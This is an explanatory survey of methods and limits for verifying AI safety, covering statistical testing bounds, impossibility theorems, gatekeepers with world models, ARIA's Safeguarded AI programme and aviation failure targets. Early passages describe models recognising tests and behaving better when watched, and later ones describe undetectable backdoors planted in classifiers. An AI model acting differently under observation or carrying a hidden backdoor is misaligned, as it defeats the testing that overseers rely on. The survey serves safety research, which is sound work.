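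When a harm requires several steps, testing each step separately can reduce the number of trials needed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) bounds the chance that an agent completes a sequence by multiplying the success rates of the separate steps, with a correction for the number of attempts. Suppose an agent can steal a file only by finding a password, logging in to a server and sending the file out. If each step succeeds at most once in 100 times, whatever happened before, a single attempt at the theft succeeds at most once in a million. About 410 trials of each step with no successes would support this bound with 95% confidence, compared with three million such trials of the whole theft. But the tester has to start some trials partway through, for example by giving the agent the password, and the bound doesn't cover an agent that finds a way to steal the file without one of the steps.

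Some models can tell that they are being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would tell which was which about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten and misbehaves only in the rest, only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean runs are informative, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs gives a bound. The tester usually doesn't know how often the model recognises tests, and a model that hides its misbehaviour might also hide that it has recognised a test.

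Calculating exact probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because BEAVER bounds what the model does with the prompt it receives. If the prompt looks like a test, the bound describes the model's behaviour in tests. A better remedy is for the developer to replay real requests with exactly the same user text and system prompt, so that nothing in the input distinguishes the copy from the original. This works well for a single reply, but an agent also opens files and calls other services. Unless the developer can reproduce those too, the agent may detect the difference at its second step.

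## What impossibility theorems rule out

Better tools could close some of the gaps in testing and verification, but several theorems show that certain verifiers cannot exist. Most of these theorems concern a verifier that has to give the right answer for every possible system. They do not rule out proving that a particular AI system is safe, though some people read them that way.

### Rice's theorem

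In 1953 Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written. "Never opens the safe" is one, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to AI to show that no verifier can decide for every AI model whether its outputs always pass a given test.

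The proof relies on the halting problem, in which Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M ever finishes running on w. Now suppose someone had a verifier for "never opens the safe".

1. Take any M and w, and write a new program: "Simulate M on w. If the simulation finishes, open the safe."
2. The new program opens the safe exactly when M finishes on w.
3. The verifier's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether M finishes.
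4. This would work for every M and w, which contradicts Turing's result, so the verifier cannot exist.

The same construction works for any other behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. If a program that runs forever without doing anything visible has the property, we choose a program Q that lacks it. The program "simulate M on w, then behave like Q" then has the property exactly when M never finishes on w. If the silent program lacks the property, we choose a Q that has it, and the combined program has the property exactly when M finishes.

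Such programs can be short and easy to read. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted.

Rice's theorem does not make every program's safety unprovable. Hoare's rules were enough to prove that the agent's budget never drops below zero.

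### Fixed networks and open-ended agents

The theorem requires programs with no fixed limit on running time or memory. A fixed network with an input of at most L bits performs a limited number of operations and stops, so a verifier could in principle run it on every possible input (about 2ᴸ of them) and test each output. This would take far too long for a language model, but the answer is still computable.

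Rice's theorem can apply to an agent even if it doesn't apply to the agent's network alone. The agent's scaffolding calls the network in a loop and lets it save notes, read them back and run code. With unlimited time and storage, such a loop can carry out any computation, so the theorem applies to the agent as a whole. Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to have a built-in limit that guarantees it will stop.

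A limit on running time makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a lot of computation. Suppose a program uses its T steps to run the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicts. If the verifier finishes early enough for the program to act on the prediction, the prediction is wrong. Pérez-Acle uses this to prove that, for some programs, a verifier that is always right must take about as long as running them for the full T steps. The finite memory of real computers hardly helps, because a machine with only a million bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

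*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) considers transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. It proves that no program can decide, for every idealised transformer of this kind, whether there is any text it accepts. The question becomes decidable if the texts have a maximum length or if the transformer calculates with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. But the paper also proves that, for a broad class of fixed-bit transformers, no method can be fast in every case.

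### NP-hardness is a worst-case cost

Verifying ReLU networks is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for verifying all of them would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

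Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes

*1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),*

which is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up m such conditions can output m only if some choice of inputs satisfies all of them at once. Extra nodes rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Proving that the output never reaches m then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution, which is hard for some puzzles.

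Sälzer and Lange show that the verification problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, a verifier can solve it in polynomial time by checking every combination of active and inactive neurons.

NP-hardness describes the hardest networks to verify, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a particular network is hard. Verifiers have settled every competition question about the collision-avoidance networks, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

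### The trilemma

Three single-author preprints from 2026 claim broader limits. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers three desirable features of a verifier:

- *soundness*: it never certifies an unsafe system
- *completeness*: it certifies every safe system
- *tractability*: it always finishes in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. Any two of these properties are possible together. A verifier that tries every case can be sound and complete but slow. Interval arithmetic is sound and fast but incomplete, because it fails to certify many safe networks. A program that approves everything is fast and complete but unsound, because it also approves unsafe networks.

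One part of the argument relies on NP-hardness and Rice's theorem, though Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem doesn't cover deployed language models, whose memory and precision are limited. The other part is meant to hold even if P = NP. It uses classifiers that take a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. A classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when 0.04 < x ≤ 0.06, so a verifier that tests only inputs outside this range can't tell the aligned one from the misaligned one.

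This step is weak because the verifier receives the system itself, so it can compare θ with 0.05. Even a verifier that can only test inputs could try x = 0.05, where the first classifier outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. That single test gives the right verdict for every classifier in the family except the one with θ exactly 0.05. The argument works only against a verifier that can't inspect the system and tests the wrong inputs.

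The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks, because a verifier with all three features would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, but here it adds little to the NP-hardness result. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims a version of the trilemma for finite systems, based on another class of hard problems. It too notes that not every specification is hard to check.

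Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. Interval arithmetic could certify this for at most 49% of the square. The shortfall is due to interval arithmetic, or perhaps to the network, which was only 95% accurate on test points. A complete verifier could probably determine whether a network this small meets the bound throughout the square.

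### Complexity and provability

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, but printing a million random digits almost certainly takes a program about as long as the digits themselves. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy as one text x. It shows that, for any sound formal system and all large enough n, the system cannot prove "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n".

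The proof is by contradiction. If there were proofs, for arbitrarily large n, that a specific text x has complexity above n, a program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this form and print its x. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n digits to write. For large n the program is shorter than n, so the complexity of x is below n, which contradicts the proof the program found.

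Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove that an object's complexity exceeds a certain limit. Hasan's preprint concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. For example, if the policy is that a car must not go faster than 50 km/h, the input could be a camera image with a million random pixels and the output 30 km/h. This case is highly complex, but one comparison proves that it complies. The preprint also recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which assumes that such proofs exist.

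### A safe program missing from every rulebook

Pérez-Acle's theorem, which is better supported, states that no rulebook certifies every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. A *rulebook* is any method of certifying programs with evidence that a machine can check in finite time, such as accepting any program that comes with a valid Lean proof of safety. The theorem holds even with no time limit on finding the evidence and no requirement to identify unsafe programs.

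One proof constructs a safe program that a sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and takes an unsafe action if it finds any. If the rulebook did certify the program, the search would succeed and the program would act unsafely, so the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checker. In a demonstration with four simple rulebooks, the extra code took fewer than 950 characters.

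The proof builds on standard results, and its practical importance is the main point open to dispute. It assumes unlimited time and memory, and the missing program is constructed only to defeat the rulebook. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs and found that monitoring each for 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. Random programs are a poor guide to what a capable agent might write, but the result supports the preprint's view that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

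### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier, which lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. For two simple training methods, an inspector who has all the weights and the training data can't tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one in feasible time. The proof, like much of cryptography, assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

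Undetectable backdoors limit verification more than NP-hardness does, because they affect the networks that a training method ordinarily produces and not just the hardest ones. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, and someone could plant a backdoor in them that no fast algorithm could detect. A fast verifier that never certified a backdoored classifier could then almost never certify an honest one, because otherwise its verdicts would distinguish the two.

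Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods. The result also doesn't rule out every defence. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that for some tasks a user can provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. An attacker who can only change the labels of training examples is also weaker. According to a preprint by Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a defender with as many labelled examples as that attacker used can work out which inputs trigger the backdoor, though the result doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists.

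### Designing for proof

Supporters of formal methods reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. Engineers can write programs with a proof of safety in mind, and a verifier can reject any program it can't prove safe. This gives up completeness, which Rice's theorem, the trilemma and the rulebook theorem all assume. The loss may be small, since the rejected programs include ones nobody needs, such as a program that searches for its own safety certificate.

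Pérez-Acle makes the same point formally. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, but the list can omit other safe programs. The Linux kernel already works this way for small extension programs called eBPF programs, loading those that its verifier can prove safe and rejecting the rest. With *proof-carrying code*, the supplier provides the proof, so the recipient only has to check it and avoids searching for one, which can take a long time.

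Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems from parts proven to have a desired property, combined only through operations that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary network finishes in a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers also finishes. They see this as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to build AI from provably safe components. Requiring trainers to supply a proof of robustness could also help against backdoors, because no valid proof exists for a backdoored model.

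Cruder verifiers reject more safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a toy language, and sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe. In a separate test on small abstract machines, a rule that accepts a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but 47.3% of those with five.

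### Networks that nobody designed for proof

A programmer whose safe program fails verification can rewrite it, as the agents in Vero did with the job-assignment program. The developer of a language model can't do this, because training set the weights and nobody knows how to rewrite them so that the model passes verification. Retraining produces another network with the same problem. Letting a verifier reject safe systems is useful only if some valuable system passes, since a verifier that rejects every network is also sound and fast.

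Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the verification competition showed that this lowers accuracy and still leaves many images without a proof.

Melo and colleagues propose another option, a filter that runs a judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with a default one it accepts. The combined system satisfies the judge whatever the network does, but it runs more slowly, and the default outputs may make it less accurate. Their example is a classifier whose confidence score must lie between 0 and 1, which a simple function can enforce. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and nobody has a complete formal definition of harmful text.

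A third option is to leave the network unverified and design the software around it so that its properties can be proved, as Moon and Varshney did with PocketFlow. None of the theorems rules this out, but the proof doesn't cover harm the network causes through actions the software permits.

The theorems don't show that it is impossible to prove how any particular language model will behave. A short proof that some existing model never does a certain thing might exist, but nobody knows how to find one for the properties that matter most. A company that used only networks with proofs about their behaviour would therefore have to give up frontier models and use networks like those in the competition, which classify images or advise aircraft.

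## Guarantees that rest on a model of the world

An action boundary can control whom an agent emails, but not what the reader does next. To prove that an action causes no harm, a verifier needs a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
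- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of the world model
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't.

The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should overestimate the danger. Ideally, public deliberation would determine how much risk the specification allows. The AI system can remain a black box, because a verifier can check its outputs one at a time. A *gatekeeper* is a program that runs this check and blocks every output that fails.

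### A gatekeeper for a power grid

European power grids run at 50 hertz (cycles per second). If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops until reserves replace the lost power. If it drops too far, protective equipment cuts off customers. In a simple world model, the frequency drops each second by

*50 × L / (2 × E) hertz,*

where L is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in gigawatt-seconds.

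Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run, and the specification is that the grid's frequency stays above 49.2 hertz if any one power source fails. The largest source supplies 1.8 gigawatts, and reserves fully replace that power within two seconds.

1. The AI proposes a plan with E = 150. The gatekeeper calculates a drop of 0.3 hertz per second, so the frequency stays at 49.4 hertz or higher. It approves the plan.
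2. The AI proposes a cheaper plan that replaces some gas plants with solar farms, which have no spinning generators. E is now 90, and the frequency could drop by 0.5 hertz per second to 49.0 hertz. The gatekeeper rejects the plan.
3. The grid can't wait for a better plan, so a backup controller uses one that has already passed.

The calculation is conservative, because it ignores any power that the reserves supply before the two seconds are up.

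Checking one plan is easier than proving that a neural network can safely adjust the grid every second for months. For such systems Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, recommends *neural certificates*. One kind is a function V that assigns every state of the grid a number of zero or more. V must meet two conditions:

- V is at least 1 in every state that violates the specification.
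- In the world model, the expected value of V never rises from one step to the next.

The chance of ever violating the specification is then at most the starting value of V. V is at least 1 at a violation, so if violations had a 10% chance, the expected value of V, with the process stopped at the first violation, would be at least 0.1. That is impossible if V started at 0.05, because its expected value never rises. If V starts at 10⁻⁹, the chance of a violation is at most one in a billion.

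A neural network can learn V from examples. A verifier must then check the two conditions for every state, so both V and the controller must be small enough for existing verifiers to handle.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
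| World model (0 to 5) | 0: assumptions implicit in the training data; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned models of cause and effect, tested against models made by people; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 0: none; 1: human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few tractable properties; 4: logic that relies on neural networks for some human concepts; 5: parts written by AI and audited by people | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want in every context |
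| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1 and 2: ad hoc or standard tests; 3 to 5: randomised tests and fuzzing | 6 and 7: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed so far; 9: a sound bound on the chance of failure; 10: such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

The proof that an agent's budget never drops below zero is close to Level 5 for the world model, because it holds whatever happens outside the program. The grid example needs at least a model of generators and reserves. One system can mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser model of its users.

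Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees require a verifier at Level 8 or above. But a Level 9 bound calculated with a black-box simulator applies only to what happens in the simulator. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, so they propose one that allows a range of behaviour. For instance, the grid model could allow any demand between 20 and 45 gigawatts, and the proof would have to hold for every level of demand in that range.

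### The chance that the model is wrong

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators disconnected almost at once. Britain's grid had reserves to cover the loss of its largest single source, about 1 gigawatt, but it lost nearly twice that. More than a million customers lost power. In the example, the gatekeeper's proof also assumes that only one source fails at a time, so it would not have covered this case.

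Call a world model *wrong* if it contains an error that could hide a harm, and *right* otherwise. The total risk is then

*P(harm) = P(harm | right) × P(right) + P(harm | wrong) × P(wrong).*

P(right) and P(harm | wrong) are both at most 1, so

*P(harm) ≤ P(harm | right) + P(wrong).*

The probability of harm is at most the probability of harm in the model plus the probability that the model is wrong. A verifier can reduce only the first term. If it proves that the chance of harm in the model is at most 10⁻⁹, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the bound is 0.010000001, or about 1%. Lowering the proven figure to 10⁻¹² would make practically no difference, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would nearly halve the bound.

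The actual risk could be much lower than 1%, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If a wrong model leads to harm in at most one in 1,000 cases, the bound drops to about one in 100,000. But the evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure has to come from outside the proof.

Model error also accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proved specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for a day but practically zero for a year.

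Ammann proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model and flag anything that doesn't fit. A monitor could detect that the frequency is dropping faster than expected and switch to a backup. This helps if the backup can act in time, but a monitor can't detect an error that has no visible effect until the harm occurs.

### A bound from many models

A gatekeeper can also consider many world models at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out what it could then guarantee. They call the models *theories* and compare them to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the gatekeeper averages the members' forecasts, the majority can drown out a correct warning. If it always uses the most pessimistic forecast, it may reject nearly everything. Their solution is to use the most pessimistic forecast among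 the theories that remain plausible:

1. Give each theory a prior probability, then update it with Bayes' rule as data arrive. The updated probability is called the *posterior*.
2. Rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest.
3. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
4. Find the highest chance of harm that any of these theories predicts for the proposed action, and reject the action if this exceeds a threshold.

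Let δ be the accepted chance that the bound fails. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the calculated chance of harm is never lower than the true one, however long the system runs. The proof uses the same argument as the certificate V. One divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior doesn't fall below that level, the gatekeeper still considers the true theory.

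Suppose three theories about the grid started with equal priors:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.0001% |
| B | 9% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 20% |

With δ = 5%, the gatekeeper can set α to 0.015. This excludes theory C and gives a bound of 0.1%, lower than the average forecast of about 0.2%. With δ = 2%, α must be below 0.0067, so theory C stays and the bound rises to 20%. With a realistic number of theories, the true one might have a prior of one in a billion. For δ = 5%, α must then be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so for almost any action, the gatekeeper will probably have to keep some theory that predicts disaster.

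Another version covers independent observations from the same distribution. It needs only one cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior and predicted chance of harm. But it holds only after "enough" data, an amount the theorem doesn't specify. The assumption about the observations also fails when the AI's own actions affect what it observes, as they would on a grid.

Both versions assume that the true theory is among the candidates and that the gatekeeper can calculate the posteriors exactly. If the gatekeeper approves only actions with a calculated risk of at most C, the chance that a given action causes harm is at most C + δ plus the chance that no candidate is true. Using many theories makes that last possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

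Bengio and colleagues tested their gatekeepers on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each pull earns a reward, but the machine explodes if the reward is too high. A game lasts at most 25 pulls. With a very small α, the gatekeeper rejected nearly every pull, so the machine rarely exploded but the player earned little. With α close to 1, the machine exploded often. With intermediate values, the gatekeeper did about as well as one that averaged the theories. For pulls with a true 50% chance of an explosion, larger values of α usually gave estimates below 50%.

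Even a gatekeeper that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold permitted a 10% risk of explosion per pull. At that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%.

Another difficulty is that two theories can agree on all the data but disagree about harm. One may predict when harm occurs and the other when somebody records it, and no data can distinguish them as long as the records are accurate. If α is small enough, the gatekeeper considers both theories. It can then avoid tampering with the records, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

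### From the bound to a predictor

Most of what has followed is theory. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that would estimate the posteriors with a neural network. Several of the researchers work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. The system would store most text as a record that someone made a claim, not as a fact, so it would treat "this plant is safe" as evidence about the speaker as well as the plant. Before releasing an answer, it would estimate how much answering raises the probability of harm compared with staying silent, and withhold the answer if the increase is too large.

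Bengio and colleagues address the worry that such a predictor might develop its own goals and distort its answers to achieve them. Training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. To cause serious harm, it would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in training favors them. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

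The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the ideal posterior rather than the real world, so the model could still be wrong. The paper gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm.

### What ARIA funded and dropped

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test guaranteed safe AI in practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. ARIA (2025) described the programme as an attempt to build "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, including certificates like V and languages for describing uncertain systems. Nine further teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's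 *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's examples of possible applications included energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA also planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It cancelled the grant that autumn. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

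ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems, though existing projects could run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Her plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million to software tools for AI agents that write models and proofs. The original plan had been to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers, but the new plan says that timely international agreement on them has become less likely.

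The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The toolkit is still under development, and the programme ends in 2027. One of the earlier application teams has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Energy grid balancing is still a possible demonstration, but ARIA reports no finished one.

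ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly, so the change doesn't show that gatekeepers don't work. But the programme has moved towards problems where the world model is mostly a description of other software, which is easier to get right than a model of a hospital or an economy. The original question, whether a gatekeeper can make a powerful AI safe to use in a physical system, is still largely untested.

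### The dispute over the physical world

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro made one of the most ambitious proposals. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both of them, it starts with simple sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications under the laws of physics. Engineers would combine these into larger systems that are also proven to meet their specifications. The hardware could be built to erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it, or not to run outside a permitted area.

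Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody can model or measure the physical world well enough for such proofs. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of ordinary conditions, in the Standard Model and general relativity. He added that engineers have reliable models based on it and can design systems to be provably safe. He also expected that proofs would require much less work with AI. That prediction has held up well, since agents now write proofs that used to take experts days.

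A critic of Omohundro's reply offered to bet that at least one everyday phenomenon depends on physics that nobody understands yet, and said he would concede if physicists broadly disagreed. The outcome wouldn't settle whether the proofs are feasible. He also pointed out that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the unusual kinds of ice that form under pressure. Scientists find the right approximations partly by experiment, and different problems need different ones. Another participant agreed with Omohundro about the physics but thought the critic was probably right about formal verification.

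Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time listing specific threats and examining each one, though he supports formal methods as one approach among several.

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Ammann, had already answered the claim that the world is too complex. They argued that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. This is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't make the chance of error small. Hatfield-Dodds's list of threats would also help, because it shows what the model needs to include.

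They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker because an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works and can often try again after a failure, whereas a gatekeeper has to account for every plan that could cause harm.

The difficulty of proving that a DNA synthesis machine is safe depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds says that Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to prove that DNA is safe for humans, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the proposal more narrowly, as machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a machine cannot make any sequence on a list requires no biology, though it doesn't show that other sequences are harmless. However,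 their paper also gives an example in which an AI must assess whether any sequence could be used to harm people, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection fully applies to that version.

### Narrow systems and general agents

Any model may be wrong, including a model of the grid, but grid engineers can compare theirs with years of operating records and add a margin for what it leaves out. A proof can also address Dickson's point about measurement by covering every true frequency within 0.01 hertz of the reading. The proof fails if a sensor breaks or an attacker falsifies its readings, so the model has to include those cases.

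Ammann cites a project of DARPA, the American defence research agency, as evidence that proofs can help protect physical machines. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems that included a manned helicopter, and the verified components, such as seL4, withstood the attacks. This is evidence about the software's security, but it doesn't show that anyone can model a whole flight. For fields such as epidemiology, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that checking whether a model is consistent may be better than checking whether it is correct.

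The complexity of the world is a much more serious objection for a general agent. Even when the world consists only of software, a program can send a series of ordinary requests that accidentally triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server. Proving that this never happens would require a model of every server the program might contact. Proving that a program resists attacks is much easier than proving that it never harms anything else. Omohundro has said that he aims to protect infrastructure from hostile AI, not to prove that a general AI behaves safely. He accepts that an AI hidden outside the protected infrastructure would be a serious problem.

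Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software tools can replace general AI. He expects people to keep using machine learning where it works better. If a tool can recommend the best next action, a user can turn it into an agent by adding a short loop that carries out each recommendation. A narrow grid controller avoids this problem because it can only propose plans for the grid.

Modelling behaviour as a range of possibilities works well for electricity demand, but much less well for people who talk to an AI. If the model allows a reader to respond to a message in any way, some possible response will be harmful, so the gatekeeper must block every message. If the model allows only likely responses, someone has to predict what a persuasive AI could talk a person into doing.

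## How jet engines and reactors get their failure figures, and whether AI systems can

The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites jet engines and nuclear reactors as examples of strong assurance. Regulators in both industries set numerical targets for failure, even though engineers there also work with imperfect models of the physical world. Companies use calculations, tests and decades of records to argue that an engine or reactor meets these targets, but nobody proves that it does. For some of the most dangerous failures, companies don't give a number.

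### Limits for engines

The American limits appear in FAA's *Guidance Material for 14 CFR § 33.75, Safety Analysis* (2007), from the Federal Aviation Administration. The European limits, in EASA's *CS-E* (2025) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, are nearly the same:

| Effect of the failure | Examples | Highest rate per engine flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The engine loses some or all of its thrust | No limit in the engine rules |
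| Major | A fire that the crew can put out, or uncomfortable vibration | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | An uncontrolled fire, or an engine that falls off or can't be shut down | 10⁻⁷ for each effect |
| Hazardous, caused by the breakage of a disk or similar part | Heavy debris that flies out through the casing | No figure required |

The figure of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, applies separately to each of seven hazardous effects that the rules list, not to engine failure in general. An engine that merely stops counts as a minor failure, because the regulators assume that the aircraft can still fly.

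A manufacturer can add up the rates of all the possible causes of, say, an uncontrolled engine fire and show that the total is at most 10⁻⁷. Alternatively, it can show that each cause has a rate below 10⁻⁸, without adding them up. An engine with 30 possible causes, each at 0.9 × 10⁻⁸, would pass by the second method, although the total is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. The rules allow this because estimates for single failures may be too imprecise to add up. Both regulators also concede that "absolute proof is not possible" at such low probabilities, and they accept engineering judgement and past experience combined with sound design and testing.

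The American figures are fairly recent. The 1984 wording in FAA's *14 CFR part 33.75 Safety analysis* (2022) required an analysis to show only that no "probable" failure would make the engine burn, burst or become impossible to shut down. FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007) brought the rule into line with Europe's. One manufacturer expected the change to add 1,000 hours of engineering work per new engine, which is very little for an engine programme and suggests that the company already had most of the analysis.

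For whole aircraft, engineers often use a figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this comes from a target of at most one accident in ten million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate. The 10⁻⁹ figure therefore applies to a single failure condition, and it depends on the round number assumed for how many such conditions there are.

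### Where the engine figures come from

Engineers usually start with a *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which they go through the parts one by one and work out what happens if each fails. A *fault tree* instead starts with an unwanted event and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must occur, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate means any one of them is enough, so their probabilities roughly add if they are small.

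Suppose an engine fire gets out of control only if fuel leaks onto a hot surface while the fire detector is already broken. In this invented example, leaks and detector failures each happen at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and nobody notices a broken detector until the next inspection. With an inspection every 1,000 hours, the detector is broken about 0.5% of the time, so uncontrolled fires happen at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With an inspection every 100 hours, the rate drops to 5 × 10⁻⁹. The figure therefore depends on inspections by the airline's mechanics as well as on the engine, which is why manufacturers must publish any inspection intervals that their analysis relies on.

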